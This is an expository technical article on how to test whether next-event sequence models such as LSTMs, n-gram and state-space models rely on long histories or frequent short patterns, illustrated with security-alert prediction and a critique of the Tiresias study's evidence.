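# Whether a sequence model's predictions rely on long event histories or on frequently repeated short patterns, and how to test the difference

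## What it means for a prediction to rely on a long history

Next-event prediction means guessing the next item in a sequence from the items before it. The best-known example is the language model, which gives a probability to every word that might come next in a text. Researchers have applied the same method to other records. *Predicting Process Behaviour using Deep Learning* (2016) treats a process log as a text and each step as a word. Esteban, Staeck and colleagues (2016), in *Predicting Clinical Events by Combining Static and Dynamic Information using Recurrent Neural Networks*, draw the same parallel for events in a patient's record, and Shen, Mariconti and colleagues (2018), in *TIRESIAS*, predict the next security alert on a computer.

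A model that predicts the next event well may draw on everything it has read so far. Or it may have memorised short patterns that recur so often that the last two or three events are usually enough. Both can produce the same accuracy. The phrase "relies on a long history" also covers several different claims, which a small example helps to separate.

Take a web server whose security software logs six kinds of alert:

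| Letter | Alert |
|---|---|
| A | a probe for Apache Struts, a framework for web applications |
| B | a probe for WordPress, a program for running websites |
| L | a login attempt with a default password |
| T | a request for files outside the folder that the site publishes |
| S | an attempt to exploit Struts |
| W | an attempt to exploit WordPress |

Each alert is an event. The history is all the events so far, and the recent window is the last *k* of them. Suppose an automated attack probes the server, tries L and T regardless of what the probe found, and then exploits the software it detected. S then comes after A, L, T, and W comes after B, L, T. The two events just before the exploit are the same in both cases, and only the probe event, A or B, differs. In a real log, dozens of alerts might separate the probe from the exploit. In this example only two do, and a run of three events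 counts as long.

### How a recurrent network carries the past

A recurrent network reads the events one at a time and keeps a fixed-size set of numbers, its recurrent state. When event x_t arrives, the network computes a new state h_t from the old state and the new event:

h_t = f(h_{t−1}, x_t)

In the simplest version, which Jurafsky and Martin (2026), in *Speech and Language Processing*, set out, f multiplies the old state and the new event by separate matrices of learned weights, adds the results and squashes the sum into a limited range. A further matrix V turns the state into one score per possible event, z = V h_t, and a function called softmax turns the scores into probabilities that sum to one:

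P(next event = j) = exp(z_j) / Σ_i exp(z_i)

If S scores 2, W scores 1 and the other four alerts score 0, the probabilities are 0.52 for S, 0.19 for W and 0.07 for each of the rest. The model predicts S. Its confidence, which is the probability it gives to the event it predicts, is 0.52.

After A, L and T the state is f(f(f(h_0, A), L), T). The formula still includes the probe, A, inside two later applications of f, and sets no point at which it must drop out. An n-event window, by construction, drops an event once n newer ones have arrived. In this sense, a recurrent network "can" use an event from far back.

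Jurafsky and Martin point out that, in practice, the state of a simple recurrent network tends to hold mostly local information. Part of the reason is that training passes each prediction error backwards through the steps, multiplying it at every step by a weight and by the slope of the squashing function. The slope of the logistic function, a common choice, never exceeds 0.25. With a weight of 1, an error that travels back ten steps shrinks to less than a millionth of its size, so the weights that might have preserved the probe receive almost no correction.

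The long short-term memory network, or LSTM, addresses this with a second store, the cell c_t, and with gates: values between 0 and 1 that the network computes afresh at each step from the current event and the previous state. In words, with the multiplication applied number by number:

c_t = forget gate × c_{t−1} + input gate × new content

h_t = output gate × tanh(c_t)

The input gate controls how much of the current event enters the cell, the forget gate how much of the old content stays, and the output gate how much of the cell reaches the prediction. To keep the probe, the network would open the input gate at A and then hold the forget gate near 1. A forget gate held at 0.99 preserves about 60% of the stored value after fifty events, while one held at 0.9 preserves about 0.5%. The original design in *Long Short-Term Memory* (Hochreiter and Schmidhuber, 1997) had no forget gate, and the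 cell fed back into itself with a weight of 1. *Learning to Forget* (Gers et al., 2000) added the gate because the value in a cell that never resets may grow without limit.

So an LSTM can keep the probe, but whether a particular trained LSTM does so has to be tested. Even a probe stored in the cell has no effect on the current prediction while the output gate is closed.

"Short-term memory" and "long-term memory" each have two meanings here. Hochreiter and Schmidhuber (1997) use "short-term memory" for what a network's activations hold while it reads, and "long-term memory" for its slowly changing weights. Shen and colleagues (2018) say a model relies on short-term memory if it uses the few events closest to the one it must predict, and on long-term memory if it uses all or much of the sequence. A short pattern learned in training is therefore long-term memory in Hochreiter and Schmidhuber's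 sense and short-term memory in Shen and colleagues' sense.

### Predicting by counting

An n-gram model has no state. It looks up the last n−1 events and predicts from what came next when those events occurred in the training data. Another name for it is a Markov model of order n−1. Let the training data be these ten alerts:

A L T S T S B L T W

The estimate for S depends heavily on how many events the model looks up:

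| Recent window | Times it occurs | S comes next | W comes next | Estimated probability of S |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| T | 3 | 2 | 1 | 0.67 |
| L T | 2 | 1 | 1 | 0.50 |
| A L T | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1.00 |
| B L T | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.00 |

Given one event, the model assigns S the highest probability. Given two, it assigns equal probabilities to the possible next events, and given three, it assigns a probability of 1 to a single next event, based on one occurrence in the training data. Longer windows are more specific, so they have fewer examples in the training data, and most long windows never occur there.

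When the current window has not been seen before, the usual remedy is back-off, which drops the oldest event and uses the counts for the shorter window. For example, the ten alerts do not contain the window W T, so the model uses the counts for T alone. Jurafsky and Martin (2025), in the n-gram chapter of their textbook, describe a popular shortcut called "stupid backoff", which multiplies the score by a fixed factor each time it shortens the window. *The COUNT* (2026) still uses it, with a factor of 0.4. With that factor, S scores 0.4 × 2/3, or about 0.27, and W scores about 0.13. These scores need not sum to one, which is not a problem if only their order matters.

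Versions of back-off differ in when they shorten the window. The shortcut does so whenever the window *together with the candidate event* has never occurred. *Infini-gram* (Liu, Min and colleagues, 2024) starts from the entire history and shortens it only until the window itself has occurred. In the toy data, S T occurs once, followed by S. After S T, the shortcut still gives W a score of 0.13, while *Infini-gram*'s rule gives it zero. *Infini-gram* also has no upper limit on window length. A counting model can therefore use a very long history, provided that exactly the same run of events is in its training data.

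### Three questions that look like one

Distant events matter for prediction if the probabilities for the next event given the whole history differ from those given only the recent window. This is a property of the sequences and doesn't depend on any trained model. The probabilities differ in the toy data, where S and W are equally likely given only L T, but the probe determines which one follows. If S always followed L T, the probe wouldn't help predict it, even if a model stored the probe perfectly. *Prediction with a Short Memory* (2016) analyzes in general mathematical terms how much a predictor needs the distant past.

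Whether distant events affect the output is a property of the model, and it can be tested by replacing A with B, leaving L T unchanged, and checking whether the probability of S changes. The probability may stay the same even though it should change given the data, because the model never learned to keep the probe in its state or to connect it to the output. It may also change because the network learned a coincidence, such as an unrelated alert that happened to precede S on a few training machines. Shen and colleagues say they cannot guarantee that their own system is free of such correlations.

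A further question is whether the change improves the prediction. Suppose a model gives S a probability of 0.60 with only L T in view and 0.75 with the probe also in view, and S does occur. S is the model's top prediction both times, so its accuracy is the same. Its loss, the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the event that occurred, falls from 0.51 to 0.29. An experimenter who measured only accuracy would conclude that the probe made no difference. One who measured only the size of the change in probability would get the same result if the probability had fallen from 0.60 to 0.45, even though the longer history would then have made the prediction worse.

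A model that uses a longer history is not necessarily better. Esteban and colleagues observe that a model with a fixed window has the advantage when the next event depends only on the last few events, because it uses only the relevant ones.

### Four sources of a correct prediction

Suppose a second machine, which was not in the training data, produces the alerts A L T S A L T. The next alert is S, and the model predicts S. It could have made that prediction in at least four ways.

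The model may have learned a frequent short pattern, such as that S is the event that most often follows T in the training data. In that case, the events before T do not affect the prediction.

The model may have memorised a long history. In that case, the run A L T occurred in training with S after it, and the model stored the whole run, which need not be frequent. *Recite, Reconstruct, Recollect* (2024), a taxonomy of what language models memorise, distinguishes between reciting heavily duplicated sequences, reconstructing predictable templates, and recollecting rarer material.

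The model may copy from earlier in the same sequence. If this machine has already shown T followed by S, the model predicts S the next time T appears. *What Survives the Reset* (2026) describes this mechanism in attention-based networks, where it works whatever the symbols mean. Recurrent models do something similar. *Sharp Nearby, Fuzzy Far Away* (2018) notes that LSTMs can regenerate words from nearby context, and *Improving Neural Language Models with a Continuous Cache* (2016) gives the network an explicit store of its earlier states for this purpose. Predicting a repeated passage accurately does not prove copying, because a model can guess part of the passage from its local wording, as *Eliciting the Recall Capacity of Linear Attention* (2026) points out. Only the extra accuracy from having seen the passage before is due to copying.

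The model may instead have learned a general rule that uses distant events, in which the latest probe determines which exploit comes after T, regardless of the events in between.

All four predict S here. The table applies the simplest form of each to this history and to three variations on it. N stands for an unrelated alert. The short pattern uses only the last event, the memorised history needs an exact match of the last three events, and the copier repeats whatever came after the previous T on the same machine.

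| History | Actual next event | Frequent short pattern | Memorised long history | Copying | General rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A L T S A L T | S | S | S | S | S |
| A L T S B L T | W | S | W | S | W |
| B L T W A L T | S | S | S | W | S |
| A L T S B N L T | W | S | no match | S | W |

All four would score perfectly on a test set of histories like the one in the top row. The other rows also show why "long history or short pattern" is too coarse a choice. Memorised runs, copying and the general rule can all make the output depend on events far back, so evidence of such dependence rules out the short pattern as the whole explanation but leaves the other three possible.

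Real networks can combine these sources, and their design can affect how much they rely on each. In a theoretical analysis of state space models (a newer family of recurrent networks), *On the Importance of Gating* (2026) finds that strong gating weakens information from the current context and so favours answers memorised in training.

### Why the source matters in use

Security logs are normally noisy. Shen and colleagues describe machines on which alerts from unrelated activity, and possibly from other attackers, fall between the steps of one attack, and on which the steps themselves come in varying order. A single stray alert breaks an exact memorised run, as in the bottom row of the table. If the stray alert comes directly after T, it also pushes T out of a one-event window, so the short pattern fails too. A rule that skips irrelevant alerts still works in both cases, if the training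 data included enough noisy examples for the model to learn to skip them. An attacker who knows that the defender's model depends on short patterns could insert harmless events on purpose.

The four sources differ in how well they handle new sequences. Memorised runs help only where a new machine repeats what some training machine did. If the test machines do that, memorisation will look as good as a rule until the model is used on a machine that does not. Copying can work on a pattern that never occurred in training, but only from the pattern's second appearance on the machine. No source helps with a kind of alert that did not exist during training, because the model has no output for it until someone retrains it.

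High average accuracy is most misleading for rare multi-step attacks. Suppose S follows T in 95 of every 100 cases, and W follows in the other five. A model that always predicts S after T is right 95% of the time but misses every attack on WordPress. Learning to use the probe could add at most five percentage points of accuracy, and the model would have to learn it from the few training sequences that contain W.

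## Mathematical results on how much history prediction needs

A short window can give good average predictions even when events depend on each other over very long distances. Sharan, Kakade, Liang and Valiant prove a general form of this in *Prediction with a Short Memory*. They compare the best possible predictor that has the whole history with the best possible predictor that has only a recent window, so their result is about the data. Other theorems, covered later in this section, give conditions under which a recurrent network has to forget.

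### The best predictor with a short window

The result uses two quantities from information theory. The entropy H(Y) is the average of log 1/P(y), and measures how uncertain Y is. With logarithms to base 2 the unit is the bit, and a fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit. Mutual information is the average drop in uncertainty about Y from learning X:

I(X; Y) = H(Y) − H(Y | X)

Here X is everything before some point in the sequence and Y is everything after it. If X determines only which of two equally likely futures will follow, the mutual information between X and Y is 1 bit.

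The KL error (short for Kullback–Leibler) compares the probabilities p given the whole history with a predictor's probabilities q:

D(p ‖ q) = Σ_j p_j log(p_j / q_j)

The KL error is the average extra loss from predicting with q when p is correct. In the web server example, suppose probes A and B are equally likely. After A L T, the exploit S has probability 1 given the whole history and 1/2 given only L T, so the KL error is log₂(1 / 0.5) = 1 bit.

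Proposition 1 of the paper states that if the mutual information between past and future is I, the best predictor limited to the last ℓ events has an average KL error of at most I/ℓ. This predictor uses the true probabilities of the next event given those ℓ events, which an n-gram model would approach with unlimited training data.

The intuition is that a surprise carries information. With only L T in view, a predictor cannot tell whether S or W comes next. When S arrives, it reveals that the probe was A, and S is now inside the window, where later predictions can use it. Every bad prediction brings a little of the lost past back into view, and the past has only I bits to give. The proof turns this into an accounting argument:

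1. The average KL error at one event equals the information that events older than the window carry about it, given the window.
2. Take a block of ℓ consecutive events. The information that the past carries about the whole block splits into ℓ terms: information about the first event, then about the second given the first, and so on. On average, these terms add up to at most I.
3. At every event in the block, the window covers all of the block so far. The events outside the window therefore lie before the block, and the error at that event is no larger than the matching term in the sum. The ℓ errors add up to at most I, so their average is at most I/ℓ.

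*Approximate Universal Prediction under Interaction* (2026) gives the identity in Step 1 for any fixed rule that summarizes the history, not only for windows. A recurrent network's state is such a summary, so the identity also gives the minimum extra loss caused by the information the state has dropped.

The information I is hard to measure on real data, but it has an upper bound under some models of the data. A hidden Markov model has n states that an observer cannot see. At each step it emits an event and moves to a new state, with probabilities that depend only on the current state. The past affects the future only through the current state, which carries at most log n of information, so I is at most log n. A window of (log n)/ε events therefore keeps the average KL error at or below ε.

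With n = 1,024, log₂ n is 10 bits, so an error of 0.1 bits per event needs a window of 10 / 0.1 = 100 events. At that error, the predictor gives the actual event a probability about 7% lower, as a geometric average, than the optimal predictor does. With natural logarithms, the ceiling is 6.93 nats and an error of 0.1 nats needs only 70 events, because 0.1 nats is a larger error, about 0.144 bits. The window length does not depend on how long the system takes to forget its starting state, and the result holds even if the system never forgets it.

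An exact predictor may need a lot of storage even when I is small. Sharan and colleagues point to known cases in which a summary that keeps everything relevant about the past must be exponentially longer than I. The bound still holds in these cases because it allows some error.

It is also uninformative when I is infinite, which can happen in quite ordinary data. *How Patterns Dictate Learnability in Sequential Data* (Morawski, Després and Rehm, 2025) studies the unavoidable extra loss from predicting with only the last k events. If the data follow a Markov process of order m, this loss is zero once k reaches m. If the data depend on p unknown constants, the loss is about p/(2k) nats, while I grows without limit. For example, suppose each machine has its own fixed mix of the six alerts. Five frequencies describe the mix, since the sixth follows from the others, so the loss with a window of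 50 alerts is about 5/100 = 0.05 nats. The full history helps here only by improving the estimates of these frequencies, and no particular distant event matters.

### A long cycle that ten symbols predict

Sharan and colleagues illustrate their result with a hidden Markov model that steps through n states in a circle, repeating the same binary sequence forever. A de Bruijn sequence is an especially clear case: a cycle in which every window of a certain length occurs exactly once. For windows of three bits, one such cycle is

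0 0 0 1 0 1 1 1

The three-bit windows around the circle are 000, 001, 010, 101, 011, 111, 110 and 100. Each occurs once, so any three consecutive bits determine the position in the cycle and therefore the next bit. Two bits don't help predict the next one, because each pair is followed by 0 once per cycle and by 1 once per cycle.

A cycle of 1,024 bits can do the same for ten-bit windows. The mutual information between past and future is log₂ 1,024 = 10 bits, which is the information needed to identify the current position in the cycle.

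| Window (bits) | Best accuracy | Actual KL error (bits) | Upper limit I/ℓ (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 50% | 1 | 2.00 |
| 9 | 50% | 1 | 1.11 |
| 10 | 100% | 0 | 1.00 |
| 100 | 100% | 0 | 0.10 |

Although the sequence has a period of 1,024 bits, a model can predict it perfectly from the eleventh bit on using only a table of the 1,024 ten-bit windows and the bit that follows each. A model that has counted its position since the start of the sequence makes the same predictions with the same confidence from that bit on. The two models then have identical accuracy and loss, so no score on this data can show whether a model has a long memory.

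An experimenter could tell the two models apart by flipping one of the last ten bits of the input. The window then matches a different place in the cycle, and the table predicts whatever bit comes next there. The flip doesn't change the prediction of the model that counts its position.

### What a window costs in data

Predicting from a short window can still require a lot of training data, because with d kinds of event, a window of ℓ events has d^ℓ possible contents. Six kinds of alert give 7,776 possible windows of five events and about 60 million of ten. The 100-event window in the calculation above has about 10^30 possible contents even with only two kinds of event.

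Predicting from counts of word runs is harder for text because the vocabulary is so large. Kong, Dexheimer and Schmidt-Hieber (2026), in *Generalization Bounds for Transformer-Based Next-Token Prediction in a Language Model*, note that in a document of T words with a vocabulary of W, a given run of r words occurs T/W^r times on average. With a vocabulary of 30,000 words, a given pair occurs on average once every 900 million words. Without further assumptions, the error of a counting model falls no faster than W^r/T.

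Sharan and colleagues show that, in general, neither the window length nor the amount of data required can be reduced much. They construct hidden Markov models on which no predictor can reach an average KL error of ε with a window much shorter than log n / ε. A simpler source shows why. It emits a long run of random bits and then repeats some of them, and a predictor cannot predict the repeated bits if its window does not reach back to the originals.

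They show that, for some hidden Markov models, any efficient algorithm needs a number of observations exponential in log n / ε. This assumes, without proof, that a certain kind of random logic puzzle is hard to tell apart from one with a hidden solution. With unlimited computing time, on the order of n² + nd observations would be enough, so the larger requirement comes from limits on computation rather than a lack of information in the data.

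These are worst cases, and real sequences have structure that a table of counts ignores. Kong and colleagues use the fact that words with similar meanings tend to have similar continuations, so what a model learns about one word can help with another. A recurrent network may therefore predict better than an n-gram model because it generalises across similar windows, without using anything from before the window.

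### Why average error hides long dependencies

The I/ℓ bound concerns average error, so its practical value depends on the task. For financial forecasting, or for guessing characters in scanned text, average error is close to what the user cares about, and a short window may be enough. But Sharan and colleagues also note that a model limited to short passages can score well on average, even though the main message of a story is not in any one short passage. For tasks like understanding a story, they argue, average error is a poor measure for both training and evaluating models.

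The web server example shows how large the gap can be. Suppose every attack consists of a probe, A or B with equal chance, then fifty routine alerts, then the matching exploit, S or W. Suppose also that the predictor is always given its position in this 52-event cycle. When the exploit is due, a window of fifty events contains only the routine alerts, so the predictor can only give S and W a probability of 1/2 each.

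| Measure | Whole history | Last 50 events |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on all events | 99.0% | 98.1% |
| Accuracy on exploits | 100% | 50% |
| Average KL error per event | 0 bits | 0.019 bits |

Neither predictor can guess the probe, so even the one that uses the whole history is less than 100% accurate. The window predictor fails completely at the one prediction that requires knowing the probe, but this lowers its accuracy by less than one percentage point. The theorem allows almost exactly this much error. The past and future share one bit at every cut between the probe and the exploit, and none at the cut between attacks, so I is 51/52 of a bit and I/50 is 0.0196 bits.

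Sharan and colleagues suggest scoring the model only at chosen time steps, so that it cannot do well just by getting the easy steps right. In language, this would be more like testing a model on questions about a text than on every next word. A milder option is to score every step but give more credit for predicting less common events correctly. They warn that a version of their theorem may also hold for such weighted errors.

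Scoring the prediction after every fiftieth routine alert is a fair test of whether the model uses the probe. If only the steps where S occurred were scored, a model that always predicts S would get a perfect score. A later section covers artificial sequences, in which the experimenter plants the dependency and so knows which steps to score.

### When a fixed window can replace a recurrent network

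The results so far concern ideal predictors. Miller and Hardt (2018), in *Stable Recurrent Models*, ask when a particular recurrent network behaves like a model with a fixed window. Their condition is stability. A network with update rule f is stable if there is a number λ below 1 such that, for every pair of states h and h′ and every input x,

‖f(h, x) − f(h′, x)‖ ≤ λ ‖h − h′‖

Reading the same event brings any two states closer together, multiplying the distance between them by at most λ. A simple recurrent network with tanh activation meets this condition if its recurrent weight matrix shrinks every vector.

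To see why this allows a fixed window, run two copies of the network over the last k events. One starts from the state that the full history produced, and the other starts from zero. Each event shrinks the gap between them by a factor of λ, so after k events the gap is at most λ^k times what it was. The starting gap is limited too, because a stable network with bounded inputs has a bounded state. If B is the largest push that one input can give the state, the two final states differ by at most ε once

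k ≥ log(B / ((1 − λ)ε)) / log(1/λ)

With B = 1 and ε = 0.01, the window must be 66 events long when λ = 0.9 and 917 when λ = 0.99. Stability therefore rules out permanent memory, but a stable network may still have a fairly long memory. If the output depends smoothly on the state, the two copies also make nearly the same prediction.

Miller and Hardt prove a similar result for training, showing that gradient descent gives the full network and its truncated version nearly the same weights. The proof requires the step size to shrink faster than it usually does in practice.

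They also tested whether requiring stability worsens performance. They trained simple recurrent networks and LSTMs on four tasks, then retrained them while forcing the weights to meet a stability condition after every update. F1 is a score for labelling the words of flight queries, and higher is better. Perplexity is the exponential of the average loss. Lower is better for perplexity and the other measures.

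| Task and measure | Simple network, ordinary | Simple network, stable | LSTM, ordinary | LSTM, stable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bach chorales, loss | 8.9 | 8.9 | 8.5 | 8.5 |
| Flight queries, F1 | 94.7 | 94.7 | 95.1 | 94.6 |
| Words, perplexity | 146.7 | 143.5 | 95.7 | 113.2 |
| Characters, bits each | 1.8 | 1.9 | 1.4 | 1.9 |

Where the stable and ordinary versions perform alike, Miller and Hardt conclude that either the task does not need long memory or the ordinary network does not have it, though the scores alone do not show which.

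The exception is LSTMs on text, where the gap is not small. Miller and Hardt argue that lost long-term memory does not cause this gap, because their condition for LSTMs is stricter than stability requires. To check, they searched the ordinary LSTMs for pairs of states that stay as far apart as possible while the network reads real text. Even the worst pairs they found moved closer together over about 80 steps for characters and 100 for words.

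This is good evidence that the networks eventually forget, though the search may have missed worse pairs. It does not show that their memory ends at 80 or 100 events, because a gap that has started to shrink can still be large enough to affect a prediction.

In *Calibration, Entropy Rates, and Memory in Language Models*, Braverman, Chen and colleagues (2019) propose a measure of how much a trained model uses the distant past. They define the model's memory at distance τ as the mutual information between its prediction and everything more than τ words back, given the last τ words. Computing this directly would take many histories that share the same last τ words, so they compute an upper limit instead, using a second model trained only on the last τ words. For an LSTM, the limit fell from 0.62 nats at five words to 0.21 at thirty. The true values may be lower, because the limit rises if the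 second model is poorly trained.

### Later results on gated and state-space models

Statisticians also use "long memory" for a series whose correlations fade so slowly that their sum is infinite. Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2020), in *Do RNN and LSTM have Long Memory?*, prove that recurrent networks generally lack it. They study networks that generate a numerical series by taking their own outputs, plus random noise, as inputs. If a simple network's activation and output functions are bounded, the correlations in its series always fade exponentially fast. An LSTM's correlations also fade this fast if its forget gate stays below some fixed value less than 1. *Long-Memory Reservoir Computing for Data-Scarce Dengue Forecasting* (2026) notes that later work extends the result to another gated network, the GRU.

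"Short memory" in this sense can still last a long time. For example, an LSTM with its forget gate held at 0.99 counts as having short memory, even though it loses a stored value slowly. The proof also covers only series that the network generates itself, and external inputs may have long memory themselves.

In *The Cost of Long Memory*, Song (2026) works out what is lost when a network's memory decays exponentially but the influence of past values in the data decays more slowly. In the target series, the weight of a value j steps back falls as a power law, j^(−α). In a network that contracts by a factor ρ at each step, the weight can be at most a constant times ρ^(j−1). With the constant set to 1 and ρ = 0.9, this ceiling is 0.39 at ten steps and 0.00003 at a hundred. A power law with α = 1.5 gives weights of 0.03 and 0.001, so the network can give recent values more than enough weight but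 distant ones far too little.

To predict such a series accurately, ρ has to approach 1. With α = 1.5, cutting the error a hundredfold requires ρ to be roughly ten times closer to 1, and even that may not be enough.

In an experiment with contractive state-space models, Song found that the largest model left about 1.1% of the variance of a power-law target unexplained. It fitted an exponential target almost perfectly when the target's decay rate matched its own, but left 4.5% unexplained when the target decayed more slowly. The difficulty therefore comes from a mismatch in decay rates, not from power laws as such.

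Song's results also show, in a new setting, that average error can hide long memory. For a standard long-memory series with strength d, predicting from only the last L values gives an average squared error about d²/L higher, in relative terms, than predicting from the whole past. With d = 0.3 and L = 100, the difference is about 0.09%.

Networks that do not contract can hold information for much longer. *Depth Enables Long-Term Memory for Recurrent Neural Networks* (Ziv, 2019) used recurrent matrices that preserve the length of the state vector. On an artificial task that required comparing the start and end of a sequence, a three-layer network succeeded with 1,350 characters, while a one-layer network succeeded with only 270. Because the task required long memory, the result does not show how much history such networks use on ordinary data.

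Many newer recurrent models contract by an amount that depends on the input. In Mamba, a widely used state-space model, each event sets a value Δ. As *Beyond State Capacity* (2026) explains, a high Δ nearly resets the state in favour of the current event, while a low one preserves it. For one component of the state with decay rate a, the share that survives a step is

exp(−aΔ)

With a = 1 and Δ = 0.001, 95% of the stored value is left after fifty events. With Δ = 0.1, less than 1% is left, and a single event with Δ = 5 reduces the value just as much. *Sessa* (2026) states that an event's influence decays exponentially with distance unless the model can hold Δ near zero over the whole interval. Song notes that such models can fall outside the theorem on contractive networks, because no single contraction rate describes them. How much history they retain depends on the input sequence.

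*On the Importance of Gating* shows that without any decay, every irrelevant event in the history interferes with the one relevant event, so some forgetting is necessary to find the relevant one.

A model that could keep the right event still has to learn to do so. *Learnability Window in Gated Recurrent Neural Networks* (2025) defines the largest distance at which the training signal stands out from the noise, given N training samples. How fast this distance grows with N depends on how the signal fades. Suppose the signal shrinks by 10% with each event of distance, and the noise falls in proportion to 1/√N. Then a hundred times more data increases the distance by only about 22 events.

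## Counting how often each history recurs in the data

The theorems in the previous section cover what sequences require and what kinds of network can retain, but not what a particular trained network uses. To find that out, some researchers have counted how often histories recur in the data. One measure is context uniqueness, which combines how rarely the run of events before a prediction occurs with how often the same event comes next. Another is how many histories in the test data also occur in the training data, a problem known as example leakage.

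Shen and colleagues used context uniqueness to argue that Tiresias, their predictor of security alerts, relies more on long-term than on short-term memory. However, a predictor given only one event can produce the same pattern of counts.

### The Tiresias study

Shen and colleagues collected 3.4 billion alerts from Symantec's intrusion prevention software on 27 days between November 2017 and February 2018. On an average day, 131 million alerts came from 740,000 machines, or about 176 per machine. The task was to predict exactly which of 4,495 kinds of alert would come next.

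The network is a variant of the LSTM with an array of four memory cells instead of one. At each step it selects one cell to update its output, which is meant to help it cope with noisy input. Shen and colleagues unrolled the network over 20 events, so training propagated prediction errors back through at most 20 events. Once trained, the network reads sequences of any length.

They used 80% of the data for training, 10% for choosing the best version of the network and 10% for testing, and no machine appeared in more than one part. In the main tests the network read a machine's sequence and predicted its last alert. They report precision, which here equals accuracy because they pooled all kinds of alert before calculating it.

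| Method | Events it sees | 1 Nov | 2 Nov | 3 Nov | 4 Nov | 5 Nov |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Markov chain | last one | 0.62 | 0.56 | 0.56 | 0.53 | 0.52 |
| 3-gram model | last two | 0.67 | 0.54 | 0.61 | 0.59 | 0.60 |
| Tiresias | whole sequence | 0.83 | 0.82 | 0.83 | 0.82 | 0.81 |

Another baseline, a sequence model learned by a spectral method, never exceeded 0.05. Shen and colleagues did not build counting models with longer windows, because the number of possible windows grows exponentially with their length. The next section covers such models.

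### The uniqueness ratio

The gap between Tiresias and the counting models could come from longer memory or from something else, such as better filtering of noise. Shen and colleagues therefore looked at the sequences behind each prediction. They took the *i* events just before the target, with *i* from 2 to 9, and calculated a ratio:

r = C(run, predicted event) / C(run)

C(run) is the number of times those *i* events occur in that order, whatever comes next. C(run, predicted event) is the number of times the network's predicted event comes directly after them.

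For example, in the ten alerts A L T S T S B L T W from the first section, a predictor that always predicts S after T is right after A L T and wrong after B L T. With *i* = 2, the run is L T in both cases. S follows L T in one of its two occurrences, so r is 0.5 for both predictions. With *i* = 3, r is 1 for the correct prediction and 0 for the wrong one.

Shen and colleagues averaged the ratio separately for correct and wrong predictions and plotted it against the network's confidence. The plots start at a confidence of 0.5 because very few predictions of either kind fell below that. The network was therefore usually confident even when it was wrong.

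For correct predictions, runs of fewer than five events had fairly low ratios. Runs of five or more were "quite unique", and the predicted event usually came next. For wrong predictions, the predicted event rarely followed the same run, at least at the lower confidence levels. Shen and colleagues concluded that the system seems to rely more on long-term than on short-term memory. They state this cautiously when discussing the plots, but call long-term memory "key" in their abstract.

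The researchers reasoned that if short-term memory dominated, the network should not do better as it observes more events. That prediction is sound, but the ratio does not test it, because *i* is the number of events the researchers looked up, and the network had the whole sequence every time. A truncation test, which a later section covers, changes how many events the network receives.

### The same pattern from a predictor that sees one event

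Suppose a sequence has 100,000 positions and ten kinds of event, and each event depends only on the one before it. Every kind has a favoured successor, which comes next with probability 0.5, and the other nine kinds share the remaining 0.5 equally. Each kind is the favoured successor of exactly one kind, so all ten are equally common. The predictor uses only the last event and predicts its favoured successor with a confidence of 0.5. It is right half the time.

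Now take one prediction, and suppose the run before it occurs M times in the data. If the prediction is right, this occurrence adds one to the top of the ratio, and on average so do half of the other M − 1:

r = (1 + 0.5(M − 1)) / M = 0.5 + 0.5/M

If the prediction is wrong, this occurrence adds nothing:

r = 0.5(M − 1) / M = 0.5 − 0.5/M

When the run is common, 0.5/M is tiny and r is close to 0.5 either way. When the run occurs only once, r is 1 if the prediction is correct and 0 if it is wrong, regardless of what the predictor did.

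With ten kinds of event, there are 100 possible runs of two. The ten that follow the favoured order occur about 5,000 times each, and the other ninety about 556 times each. There are a billion possible runs of nine, far more than the 100,000 positions in the data. About 91% of positions follow a nine-event run that occurs nowhere else in the data. The average ratio is the average of 1/M over all positions, which equals the number of distinct runs divided by the number of positions.

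| Events looked up | Distinct runs in the data | Average ratio, correct predictions | Average ratio, wrong predictions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 100 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 5 | about 28,000 | 0.64 | 0.36 |
| 7 | about 73,000 | 0.87 | 0.13 |
| 9 | about 94,000 | 0.97 | 0.03 |

As the run gets longer, the ratio approaches 1 for correct predictions and 0 for wrong ones, even though the predictor never uses more than one event. So the pattern Shen and colleagues found is not by itself evidence of long memory.

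It is unclear how much of their result comes from this effect. With 4,495 kinds of alert there are about 20 million possible pairs and 1.8 × 10^18 possible runs of five, so runs should become rare at shorter lengths than in the example. But they had far more data, and the three most common alerts made up 52% of their training events, which makes some runs much more common than others. They also do not say which data they counted the runs in, and the calculation above assumes that each prediction is in the data used for the counts.

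### What the ratio can and cannot show

An experimenter could easily fix part of the problem by leaving the prediction's own occurrence out of the count, or by counting the runs in separate data. For the one-event predictor, the ratio would then average 0.5 at every window length, for both correct and wrong predictions. Most nine-event runs would drop out because they have no other occurrence to count. Reporting M alongside the ratio would also help, because a run that occurs once has a ratio of 1, and so does a run that occurs 10,000 times with the same successor every time.

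A more basic problem is that, even with unlimited data, the counts can't show whether a network uses the probe. Suppose A L T is always followed by S, and B L T by W, but a network predicts S whenever it sees T. The network is right after A L T, where the corrected three-event ratio is 1, and wrong after B L T, where the ratio is 0. The ratios correctly reflect that the probe matters in the data, even though the network ignores it.

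If the counts show that the two preceding events usually leave several possible successors, a predictor that sees only those two events will often be wrong. The counts also show how few examples a counting model would have to learn from at each window length. If a particular five-event run never occurred in training, the network cannot have memorised it, so a correct prediction there must come from a shorter pattern, a more general rule or copying from earlier in the same sequence. Rare runs are therefore evidence against the network recalling a long history whole, but not against it using long histories in other ways.

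### The other evidence for long memory in Tiresias

Tiresias's lead over the counting models is better evidence than the ratio. It beat the 3-gram model by 16 to 28 percentage points, so it does something the 3-gram model cannot. But the lead does not show how many events Tiresias needs, and three or four might be enough. Part of the lead may also come from sparse counts in the 3-gram model, which did slightly worse than the Markov chain on 2 November although it used one more event. Extra context should not hurt a model that has enough examples of each window or falls back well on shorter windows when it doesn't.

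Shen and colleagues also followed the network step by step through an attack on web servers. The attacker probed the server, then tried several exploits against Apache Struts, then others against WordPress and similar programs. On one machine, the network correctly predicted a Struts exploit that had not yet occurred there. The events leading up to it had already appeared several times. Shen and colleagues consider this a good example of long-term memory.

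The model could not have copied that exploit from earlier in the sequence, because the exploit had not occurred on the machine before. The example also makes it less likely that the last event alone determined the prediction. However, the combination of the last two or three events may have been new on that machine but common in the training data.

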